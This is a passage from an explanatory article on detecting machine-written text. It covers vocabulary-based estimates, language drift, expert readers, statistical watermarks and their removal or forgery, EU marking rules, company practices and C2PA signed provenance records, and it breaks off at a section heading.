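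The comparison with machine writing in general is difficult because human writing may be changing too. Much of the evidence comes from words that chatbots overuse. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) compared the frequency of such words in biomedical abstracts with earlier trends and concluded that language models had processed at least 10% of the abstracts published in 2024.

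Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, refined the method and applied it to 1.2 million full papers. They began with 379 marker words, none tied to a particular subject. For each word, they fitted a straight line to its use from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to predict how many later papers would contain it without language models. If *q* is the observed share of papers with the word, *h* the predicted human share and *m* the share among papers written with AI, then

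share of papers written with AI = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with the word acting as a crude detector. Nobody can observe *m*, the share of AI-involved abstracts that contain the word, but it can't exceed 1, so setting it to 1 gives a minimum for AI involvement. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with a predicted 33%. If the prediction is right, at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of abstracts involved AI. Counting papers that contain any of a larger set of markers brings *m* closer to 1 and raises the minimum.

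By this method, 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025. A single edited paragraph can be enough for a paper to count, so 89% is not the share of text that machines wrote. Among random 255-word passages, 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections showed signs of AI assistance.

The minimum depends on the predicted share of abstracts that would contain "these" without AI editing. If people had started using the word more because of chatbots, and that share were now 40%, the minimum would be 17%, not 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may copy chatbot words or deliberately avoid them, and that nobody knows which effect is stronger. They expect both effects to be small compared with direct editing, and cite a mid-2025 survey in which over 70% of researchers reported using language models for help with writing.

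*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" within papers rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. If every researcher had slowly absorbed a few new words, the words would have spread more evenly. The clustering seems more likely to come from some researchers running their papers through a chatbot, though heavy chatbot users may also be the people who imitate its style most.

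Marker words also go out of date. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became much less common in preprint abstracts soon after people identified it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024, while "significant" kept becoming more common. Newer models have also stopped using "delve", according to *Beyond Via* (2026). A paper without the word could have been written by a person, written by a newer model, or edited to remove it.

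### What people say aloud

Unscripted speech shows, at least approximately, which words people choose themselves, because they rarely consult a chatbot in the middle of a sentence. In written text, a reader can't tell whether the author chose "delve" or accepted it from ChatGPT.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compares 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, half recorded before 2022 and half after. Of 20 words that chatbots overuse, 14 became more common, five of them significantly. The weighted average rise was about 23%, compared with 3% for synonyms. But "crucial" and "realm", which chatbots also overuse, became significantly less common. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out that the changes continued earlier trends.

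Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) accounted for existing trends in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, a study they have since extended to April 2026. They used software to pick out 824,634 podcast episodes with spontaneous conversation. For each chatbot word, they combined other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT, then used the combination's later path to estimate how the word's use would have changed without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to 44% above the estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It later fell to 15% below, perhaps because speakers had learned that it sounded like AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their estimates.

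An experiment with 496 people showed how writers and speakers could pick up words from a chatbot. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". When they later described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The test came minutes after the game, so the experiment didn't measure how long the habit lasts.

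Human language has moved toward that of models, but only modestly in speech, where the change is partly reversible. In scientific papers, by contrast, the use of some chatbot words grew by more than 3,000%. Speech and academic prose differ in many ways, but a gap this large suggests that most of the change in papers came from direct use of AI.

### Why drift changes the likelihood ratio

If people who don't use chatbots begin to write like them, detectors will wrongly flag more human texts, and a reader can't correct for that by adjusting the base rate. If the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 3% while sensitivity stayed at 90%, the likelihood ratio of a flag would fall from 90 to 30. At a base rate of 10% machine-written text, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 91% to 77%.

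The phrase "rather than" shows how quickly a clue to machine writing can lose value. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, gave GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, the titles and abstracts of real papers on language technology and had it write the rest. For papers from 2019, the model used the phrase 18 times as often as the original authors. For papers from 2026, it used it only about twice as often, mainly because the authors themselves were using it much more.

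Some of those 2026 authors presumably used AI, so the factor of two doesn't show how well the phrase separates models from unaided people. Measuring that would require recent papers known to be free of AI. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), which tests language models as detectors, has the same problem. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, a higher rate than on older text. The flagged articles could be false positives or machine-written articles that Pangram missed.

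Drift also weakens comparisons with a person's earlier work. In the three-word example, a student whose style has drifted halfway to the chatbot's would have exactly the same averages as a student whose sample is half machine-written, so Delta can't be used to distinguish them.

### Readers who recognize machine text

Some people are very good at spotting machine text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge 300 nonfiction articles, half from American publications and half written by language models under the same headlines. On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely or never wrote with language models were confident in their answers but did little better than chance, catching 57% of machine articles and wrongly flagging 52% of human ones. Five people who often used models for writing caught 93% and wrongly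 flagged 3%.

The majority vote of those five misclassified only one of the 300 articles, which was machine-written. It stayed accurate even when the researchers paraphrased the machine text or told the model which giveaways to avoid. The vote made no errors on the 150 human articles, so its true false-positive rate on similar articles is probably below 2%.

A single expert is much less reliable than the majority vote of all five. Across all 300 articles, the individual readers' false-positive rates ranged from 1% to 12%. One reader flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that included text by Claude. Another caught none of the 30 machine articles written to avoid giveaways, because the articles' contractions and slang seemed human. A professor with a strong feeling about an essay is like one of these readers judging alone.

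The experts also did more than apply a list of clues. They mentioned vocabulary in just over half of their explanations, but they also noticed predictable structure, a lack of surprising ideas, and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. When they wrongly flagged a human article, it was often because of its vocabulary, typically a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

The dash is an even worse clue on its own. In early 2025, the experts cited dashes as a sign of human writing, whereas many readers now see them as a sign of AI. Dash use also varies greatly between models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found none in text from Meta's Llama, but about seven per 1,000 words from GPT-4.1 even after the researchers told it not to use them. On web pages, Pew Research Center found that dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. But an article from McGill University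 gives a rate equivalent to about 16 per 10,000 for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages from before ChatGPT, so plenty of people were already using dashes more often than they appear on the average web page now.

"Not X but Y" is also a weak sign of machine writing. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that its rate in language-technology papers rose by only about 30% between 2019 and 2026, while the related form "X, not Y" became four times as common. Their software also mistook many other phrases for these patterns in the older papers, so the rise in "X, not Y" is probably even steeper. A reader who looks only for "not X but Y" may miss the form that current models prefer.

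## Watermarks in generated text

Words like "delve" lose their value as evidence of machine writing when writers and models change their habits. A watermark avoids this problem because its pattern comes from a secret key, not from writing style.

### Steering choices that hardly matter

A language model often has several good candidates for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Normally a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, the software instead uses a number calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random, and "grey" appears in some sentences and "overcast" in others. But someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the word choices match them more often than they would by chance.

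Anthropic compares watermarking text to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The game would feel the same to the players, but anyone who knew pi and had a list of the moves could work out that the moves came from pi.

### Counting green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the watermark that is easiest to calculate. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then raises the scores of the green tokens. The lists change at every step, so no token is always green.

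In one of the team's tests, half the vocabulary was green and the boost multiplied a green token's odds relative to a red one by about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the boost makes the model pick "grey" 88% of the time. If a red word has a 99% probability and a green alternative has 1%, the boost raises the green word's probability only to 7%. The watermark therefore has less effect when the model is nearly certain of the next word.

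To test a text, the detector counts its green tokens. If *T* is the number of tokens and γ the green share of the vocabulary, then

z = (green tokens − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Someone writing without the key should use about 100 green tokens in a text of 200 when half the vocabulary is green. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens therefore has a z-score of 30 / 7.07 = 4.24, which would happen by chance in about one unwatermarked text in 90,000. (This is not the chance that a person wrote the text, which also depends on the base rate.)

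Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, for a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. Their watermarked passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the test detected 98.4% of them. In most of the passages it missed, the model had few likely next tokens to choose from, often because it was reproducing memorized human text.

### Why a match can be strong evidence

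With these error rates, a match is more than 30,000 times as likely for a watermarked text as for an unwatermarked one. If only one text in 1,000 came from the watermarked model, about 97% of matches would be right. At the same base rate, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would be right about only 8% of the texts it flagged.

The false-positive rate also stays low on kinds of human writing the company never tested, because the lists of green tokens are random. A second-language writer with a small vocabulary is no more likely to choose green tokens than a novelist. This is a big advantage over detectors that measure how predictable a text is.

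The calculation assumes, among other things, that each token is independent evidence. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article gains a green token every time it repeats the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once, or using more of the preceding tokens to create the lists.

Another assumption is that the text was written independently of the key. An article that quotes several paragraphs from a watermarked chatbot breaks this assumption, even if its author wrote everything else, and so does a forgery. These cases may be rare, but they can easily outnumber chance matches, which occur at a rate of only 3 in 100,000. If one human text in 1,000 contained enough quoted or forged material to match, the likelihood ratio would fall from over 30,000 to about 950. A match would still be strong evidence, but its strength would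 depend mainly on how common quotation and forgery are, rather than on the calculated rate of chance matches.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, which replaces the green list with a knockout tournament. At each step, the software uses the key and the previous four tokens to assign every candidate token a random value of 0 or 1 for each round. In a three-round tournament, it draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. It pairs them off, and the candidate with the higher value in each pair advances, with ties settled at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

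One round with two equally likely words shows why this doesn't have to favor either word overall. The software draws two candidates, which are different words half the time and the same word otherwise.

| Value of "grey" | Value of "overcast" | Chance that "grey" wins | Average value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
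| Average of the four cases | | 50% | 0.625 |

The four cases are equally common, so "grey" still wins half the time, as it would without a watermark. But the winner's value averages 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a word chosen without the key. The detector tests for this excess. Dathathri's team calls the method "non-distortionary" when each match has exactly two competitors. Larger matches make the watermark easier to detect but change how often the model uses each word.

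The team generally used 30 rounds, so a 200-token text gives 6,000 values. Without a watermark, these are like tosses of a fair coin, and their average would exceed 0.526 only about 3 times in 100,000.

This calculation applies to the plain average. Google's researchers also proposed a weighted average and a neural network trained to recognize watermarked text. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) notes that the weighted version has no simple formula for how unwatermarked text will score. The false-positive rate of a trained network has to be measured on human writing, as with any other detector. In *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday report that no company has published the calibration of a text watermark it has deployed. An outsider therefore can't assume that the detector for Claude or Gemini has the error rate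 that is possible in theory.

### Short passages, code and facts

Short texts contain few word choices, so chance has more influence on their watermark scores. Fixed facts are hard to watermark in a text of any length because they leave little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", regardless of the watermark key.

In the one-round example, two equally likely words raised the winner's average value to 0.625. If the model is 99% sure of one word, the average is only 0.505. A text would need about 256 tokens to reach an expected z-score of 4 with an average of 0.625, but more than 160,000 with an average of 0.505. Using thirty rounds provides more evidence per token, but it doesn't add alternatives when the model is nearly sure of one word.

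Computer code is also hard to watermark because much of it must be exact. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Detection on code was near chance. The watermark lowered the share of correct programs by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other.

### How much of a text has to come from the model

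A long document can match even if the model wrote only a small share of it, so a match doesn't show how much of the text the model wrote. In Kirchenbauer's test, about 80% of the tokens in watermarked text were green, compared with the 50% expected in human text. The next table gives the share of a document that the model must have written, at those rates, for the expected z-score to reach 4.

| Length of document | Share of tokens the model must choose |
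|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 47% |
| 1,000 tokens | 21% |
| 10,000 tokens | 7% |

A student who had a watermarked model rewrite one page of a 15-page dissertation chapter could therefore get a match for the whole chapter. The same student could have it correct 5% of the words in a short essay without triggering a match, because the expected z-score would be only about 1. Claude's thresholds are not public, so its figures will differ, but any test that adds up evidence over a whole document works this way.

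Anthropic accepts that a match doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. It expects the watermark to be too faint to detect when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word.

Testing each part of a document separately would help. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta's research laboratory with a test that searches for the stretches of text that carry the mark. The test could still find them when other writing had diluted the watermarked text tenfold. A teacher could then see that the evidence came from one page, but not whether the student had pasted that page from a chatbot or asked one to rewrite it.

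### Removing a watermark

Changing a few words does little to a green-list watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 green tokens in which an editor changes 200. Each change can turn two tokens red, because the new token also alters the list for the next one. Even if the editor knows the lists and makes the most damaging changes, 600 green tokens remain and the z-score is 6.3. An editor who doesn't know the lists would leave about 800 green tokens and a z-score of about 19.

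SynthID-Text is more sensitive to scattered edits because each token's values depend on the four tokens before it. If someone changes 5% of the tokens at random, about 77% of the five-token sequences remain unchanged. If they change 20% at random, about a third do, and changing every fifth token would leave none. This fits Anthropic's statement that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely but a full rewrite will.

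Most people who want to remove a watermark won't count tokens, because they can have a model without a watermark paraphrase the text, which replaces most of the original word choices at once. (Claude would add a new watermark to its paraphrase.) A GitHub tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark received more than ten thousand stars, the site's form of bookmark, within a week of Anthropic's announcement. Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody had published evidence that it worked.

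Better watermarks can make removal harder, but they probably can't prevent it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, treat strong watermarking as impossible against someone who adapts to the test. They propose that companies instead get a certificate before release, issue signed detector reports and recalibrate the detector as conditions change.

### Forging a watermark

Forgery is worse for honest writers, because it can create false evidence against them. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich, who sent many queries to a watermarked model and used the answers to reconstruct the watermark's pattern. They could then put the watermark on human-written text with a success rate above 80%, for less than $50 in queries. The attack worked on schemes previously considered secure, but it doesn't show how hard Claude's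 or Gemini's watermark would be to forge.

A forger who wanted to frame a student by adding a watermark to their essay would have to change its wording, because the watermark is in the words. A saved copy of the original would expose the changes. An anonymous article or leaked memo lacks this protection because there may be no known original to compare it with.

### One key for each company

Anthropic's key can detect only Claude's watermark, so a test using it would not flag an essay written by ChatGPT. Watermarks also do not help with open-weight models, because whoever runs such a model controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out. Dathathri and colleagues therefore recommend watermarks as a complement to ordinary detectors, which can try to recognize text from any model.

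A teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student might have used would want to test for every company's watermark, but each extra test adds a chance of a false match. At a threshold of 4, testing one human text against 95 independent keys would produce a false match about 0.3% of the time. The likelihood ratio would fall from more than 30,000 to about 330.

Raising the threshold can fix this without missing many more watermarked texts. A threshold of about 5 brings the combined false-positive rate for 95 keys back to 3 in 100,000. A 200-token text would then need 136 green tokens instead of 129, far fewer than the average of 159.5 in Kirchenbauer's watermarked texts. The person reading the result still needs to know how many keys the service tried, because the same score is weaker evidence after 95 tests than after one.

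*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) examines how false matches increase when a company uses separate keys to identify its customers. If a company gave a million customers separate keys and tested a human-written text against all of them at a threshold of 4, it would get about 30 false matches. Anthropic states that its watermark can't identify a user or organization. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can confirm this, because separate keys would leave no visible trace in the text.

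### What European law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required the output of generative AI systems to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*.

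The law doesn't prescribe a method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, gives companies one voluntary way to show that they comply. It requires an invisible watermark in free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, but exempts texts under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A PDF or Word file needs both a watermark and a signed record of its origin.

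Companies that sign the Code must also provide a way to detect their marks, usually free of charge. For free-form text, they may limit access to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organizations, because the results may be misleading. By February 2, 2027, they must make their detection services work together. One option is to put a public "signpost" in the text that shows which company's detector to use. This would also avoid the false matches that come from trying every key.

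The Code is less demanding about proof. Companies have to measure their error rates and test whether their marks survive paraphrasing and translation, but they may use their own benchmarks until recognized ones exist. Lilian Edwards, a specialist in internet law, thinks a removable watermark may still satisfy Article 50(2) because of the feasibility clause. She also points out in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* (2026) that the law exempts AI that merely assists with standard editing, but doesn't forbid companies from marking the edited text.

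About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, but that isn't a count of watermarked chatbots. The European Commission's later list has 95 signatories to the section for AI providers and 192 to the section on labelling published content, including Bulgari, Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania. Some organizations signed both sections.

### What the companies do

Anthropic and Google are the two large providers known to watermark chatbot text. Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic applies a version of the same method worldwide, including when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

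Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists older models as well as those released since August. Text from six of the older models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

Anthropic's detection service is in private preview. Public authorities, news organizations, researchers, universities and civil society groups in the EU can apply, as can some companies that need to check their own output. A university could therefore get access, but a student accused of using Claude could not. But the Code requires companies to provide a signed copy of a detection result on request, so the student could ask the university for one.

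OpenAI built a text watermark but explained in 2024 why it was not releasing it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the company worried that people could remove the mark, that even a low error rate would produce many false matches at ChatGPT's scale, and that the watermark would disproportionately burden non-native speakers who rely on AI for writing help. OpenAI has since signed the Code and says it aims to extend its marks to text. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI's efforts still focused mainly on images and audio.

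Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have also signed the provider section, but a signature doesn't show what method a company uses for text or whether the method is already in use. Meta's clearest public step is TextSeal, which gives each candidate token a random number *R* between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for that token. The basic method would give the same answer every time to the same prompt, so TextSeal switches randomly between two keys. Sander and colleagues describe it as research and don't report that Meta's chatbot uses it. Microsoft's Foundry service carries Claude's watermark when customers use Claude there, but this doesn't show whether Microsoft watermarks text from its own models. Mistral offers some models as downloads, and users who run them could switch off any watermark applied during sampling.

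### Checking Claude from outside

Without a key, it is hard to tell whether a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 to write a sentence ending in one of four words, and varied the text just before that word. A watermark should make the model favor different words after different text. Ten versions of the test found no sign of one, even though Anthropic had announced that the model was watermarked.

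One possible reason is that Claude was copying text from the prompt in the tests. SynthID-Text skips the watermark when the same short sequence has already appeared, to avoid repetitive writing. If Claude's software also counts sequences in the prompt, the watermark would have been off at the point the tests measured.

Desyatirikov then had Claude write out a 40-digit number before choosing a fruit. Changing only the last digit moved the share of answers naming the favored fruit by up to 57 percentage points in Fable 5.1, but by only 7 points in Haiku 4.5 and 12 in Sonnet 5, two Claude models then without watermarks. After Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 as watermarked, its figure rose to 47 points and its pattern resembled Fable's, which is good evidence that the test was detecting a watermark. But Haiku 4.5 barely changed when Anthropic added it to the list, and an unrelated model with no watermark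 showed a shift of 59 points. The planned test on Fable was also formally inconclusive because the model had refused to answer more often for some digits than others. Only Anthropic's detector could confirm whether the test was detecting a watermark, and Desyatirikov had no access to it.

### Does it make the writing worse?

The strongest public objection to Claude's watermark was about its effect on the prose. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, John Gruber argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. A writer who asks for help wants the best word every time, and Gruber objects to a secret key influencing the choice between "grey" and "overcast" at all.

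Anthropic replies that it found no effect of watermarking on content, creativity or readability in internal tests. It also cites Google's experiment with about 20 million Gemini responses, in which thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02% between watermarked and ordinary text. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Gruber is right that these ratings are a crude test, since hardly anyone clicks thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" instead of "pineapple". Google's smaller study is more convincing. Raters compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. But those answers came from Gemma 7B, a much weaker model than Claude, and a test of helpful answers may miss differences in wording that a careful stylist would notice.

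A watermark doesn't have to make the text worse, though Gruber argues that it must by definition. His argument fits green lists, which change how likely each word is. In the non-distortionary version of SynthID-Text, "grey" is chosen as often as it was before, and an ordinary chatbot already uses random numbers to choose words. A model that always picked its most probable word would have no such choices to watermark. A smaller drawback is that repeated responses to the same prompt become more alike when they all use one key.

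Under the European Commission's final Code, companies' terms or documentation must prohibit removing marks from a file's metadata. Gruber also suggests that the European rules, taken literally, would make companies forbid users from rephrasing a chatbot's answers, but the Code's required ban doesn't cover the words themselves.

Nemecek and colleagues found that the watermark changed the prose of the two open models they tested no more than a different random seed did. That supports Anthropic's account of the method, but Claude's exact settings are secret. Anthropic could answer the objection much more directly by publishing matched samples of Claude's writing with and without the watermark.

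## C2PA and signed records of origin

A Content Credential, the signed record of a file's origin and edits, avoids Gruber's objection to watermarks because it leaves the writer's words alone.

C2PA, the coalition behind a standard for signed records of origin, drew on Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and on Project Origin, a BBC and Microsoft project, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The standard was first used mainly for pictures, and in October 2023 Leica released the first consumer camera that attaches these records. The coalition's steering committee now includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it has more than 400 other members, according to a guide by IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry.

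### Inside a Content Credential

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article and signs it. The record of origin, called a manifest, contains assertions, a claim and a signature. Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification defines all three (C2PA, 2026).

Assertions are statements about the article. One must record whether the software created the article from scratch or opened an existing file. When a language model generates the content, C2PA's implementation guidance also calls for a "digital source type" label, which lets a chatbot's maker disclose that a machine wrote it.

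Another assertion holds a hash of the article, a fixed-length number that software calculates from the text. Changing even one comma changes the hash, and nobody has published a practical way to write a second article with the same hash. C2PA calls this a "hard binding" because it ties the record to one exact text.

The claim lists the assertions, gives a hash of each and names the software that made the record. The signer signs the claim with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone edits an assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they then edit the claim to hide this, the signature check fails.

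A certificate authority issues a certificate that connects the public key to a name. C2PA publishes a trust list of authorities that validators (programs that check records) should accept. Anyone can make a certificate for themselves, so a record can have an intact signature and still come from an unknown signer. C2PA calls such a record "valid" and uses "trusted" only for records whose certificate leads back to a trust list.

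IPTC explains that only hardware and software can now sign manifests under C2PA's conformance program, so the main certificate usually names a product. A newspaper that wants its own name in the record has to add an identity assertion and sign it with a second certificate. Without that assertion, the record shows which software signed the ferry article but doesn't reliably show who wrote or published it.

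### What a validator checks

The specification lists the main checks in no particular order, but some depend on others. A workable sequence is:

1. Find the record, either inside the file or at an address that the file or web page gives.
2. Check the time stamp, in which an independent service certifies when the signature existed. This has to come before the certificate check, because an expired certificate is still good if it was in force at the time of signing.
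3. Trace the certificate to an authority on the trust list, and check the signature on the claim.
4. Check whether the authority has since revoked the certificate. Validators may skip the online version of this check because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is reading.
5. Compare each assertion with its hash in the claim, and check the records of any earlier works, or "ingredients", that went into this one.
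6. Recalculate the hash of the article and compare it with the hash in the record.

If the last check fails, the failure doesn't show whether someone changed the text or the record belongs to a different article. A record without a time stamp also stops validating when its certificate expires, even if nobody has changed the article.

### Three ways to attach a record to text

Image files, PDFs and Word documents can hold data that readers don't see. Plain text has only its characters, so attaching a record to it is harder. Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification, from April 2026, offers three methods for text. Encypher, a company that sells text signing, has published a free software library for all three.

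| Kind of text | Where the record goes | What the hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Invisible characters at the end | The text without the record, in a standard encoding |
| Structured text, such as computer code | A comment or a header block | The exact bytes of the file, except the record |
| HTML web page | A script or link in the page's head | The file, except a record stored inside it |

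The method for plain text uses variation selectors, Unicode characters that normally follow another character to specify which version of it to display. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can encode any file by replacing each byte with a variation selector. The manifest in one of the specification's examples is 4,213 bytes, which would add more than 4,200 invisible characters to plain text, about as many as the visible ones in the ferry article. A web form with a character limit might well cut off the manifest.

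The comment method suits formats that already allow comments. A Python programmer can put the record's address in a comment on the first line, where Python will ignore it. Another free library, writerslogic's *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*, also lists SQL, Markdown and a subtitle format as supported. On a web page, a link in the head can point to a record stored elsewhere, or a script element can contain the record itself, and the browser displays neither.

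The C2PA specification allows the invisible-character method only where no other method is feasible, according to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a library for that method. But this method is the only one of the three designed to survive copying and pasting.

### One article after publication

Suppose the newspaper links to the record in the head of its web page and also sends subscribers a plain-text version with the invisible characters. The results in the next table follow from where each record sits and what its hash covers.

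| What happens to the article | Record in the web page | Invisible record in the plain text |
|---|---|---|
| A reader opens the original | Survives and validates | Survives and validates |
| A reader copies the whole text into another program | Disappears | Survives and validates if the program keeps the characters |
| A blogger quotes a middle paragraph | Disappears | Disappears |
| A blogger quotes the last paragraph | Disappears | May survive, but fails |
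| Someone corrects a typo in a saved copy | Survives, but fails | Survives, but fails |
| Clean-up software deletes invisible characters | Survives, but fails if the file changes | Disappears |
| Someone retypes the article | Disappears | Disappears |

A publisher's own systems can invalidate or remove the record before anyone copies the article. If the newspaper's server inserts an advertisement into the HTML file after signing, the hash no longer matches. IPTC also warns publishers that they will probably have to configure their content management and delivery systems not to strip the record.

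Copying the text of a web page loses the record, because the record is stored in the page's head. Copying the plain-text version keeps the record usable only if the reader selects everything, including the invisible characters at the end. A validator converts the text to a standard form before hashing it, so it doesn't matter whether a program stores "é" as one character or as an "e" and an accent. The conversion doesn't straighten curly quotation marks, so if a program straightens them, the record will fail validation.

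When a blogger accurately quotes the last paragraph of a signed article, the validator reports the same mismatch it would report for tampering. If the blogger pastes in the ends of two signed articles, the text contains two records and the validator rejects both. The blogger could avoid this by making a new record that lists the articles as ingredients, but that requires signing software.

Encypher sells a way to mark each sentence separately. The Innovator's *Cryptography Could Be The Key To Helping Media Thrive* describes the method in an interview with Erik Svilich, who runs the company and co-chairs C2PA's text group. Encypher's open verification software doesn't read the sentence marks, so anyone checking a quoted sentence depends on the company's own service.

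Clean-up software can delete the invisible characters that hold the record without changing any visible words or leaving a sign that the record existed. People have good reasons to use this software, since some invisible characters make detectors flag human writing. A teacher who uses both the record and a detector should therefore read the record before cleaning the text.

Retyped text has no signed record to validate, but the newspaper may be able to recover the record if it stored a copy in a database. C2PA allows a "soft binding" for this, such as a fingerprint that software can calculate from the content and look up. These matches can be approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review them. If the article was published, searching the web for one of its sentences would often find the original too.

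### The Unicode document

In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (January 2026), Constable and Hadley raised the invisible method with the technical committee that maintains the Unicode standard. They accept that the characters are valid but argue that C2PA's use of them breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors. C2PA had not consulted the committee on the design.

Unicode has deprecated or abandoned several attempts at invisible markup, including characters that marked a text's language. When the committee considered an earlier proposal for two invisible characters to declare AI use, its experts replied that such information belongs in higher-level markup, because control characters can break search and the display of some scripts. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's design is unlikely to harm search or display, so this objection is weaker than the one about conformance.

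The conformance problem could still matter in practice, because the method depends on thousands of unrelated programs leaving variation selectors alone. Unicode's rules don't provide for long strings of these characters, so C2PA would have trouble persuading a developer whose program deletes them that this is a bug.

Constable and Hadley think the EU's marking rules may have created the urgency. They feared regulators would expect metadata even in a .txt file, and reported that Microsoft would argue for excluding plain text. The EU's code of practice later settled on watermarks for chatbot answers and kept signed records for files such as PDFs. The Unicode document makes no proposal, but raises the question of whether the two organizations should set up a formal liaison.

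### What a valid signature proves

If every check succeeds, the reader knows that neither the text nor the assertions have changed since they were signed. The certificate shows whose key made the signature, and a time stamp shows that the signature existed by a certain date. Unlike a detector's result, these conclusions don't depend on the style of the writing.

None of this shows that the assertions are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls C2PA a "declarative" system and points out that legitimate signers can sign misleading statements. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that verification also can't reveal events that nobody recorded. If a chatbot drafted the ferry article and the newspaper's software left this out, the record would still validate. Under C2PA's specification, readers decide whether to believe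 the assertions, based largely on who signed them.

Someone could also remove the newspaper's record and sign the same article with another certificate and different assertions. The new record would be valid too. A stored copy of the original record with an earlier time stamp would reveal the replacement, but only if a reader thought to look for it.

Researchers also disagree with C2PA's supporters about its security. Golaszewski and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that nobody should yet rely on it for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. IPTC is more confident because C2PA uses the same kind of cryptography as online banking and has fixed early problems, for example by requiring secure time stamps. However, version 2.3 still lets a validator accept a record with no time stamp if its certificate has not expired. Even flawless security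 would only protect a signed statement from tampering, without showing that it was true.

### Retyping machine text into a signing editor

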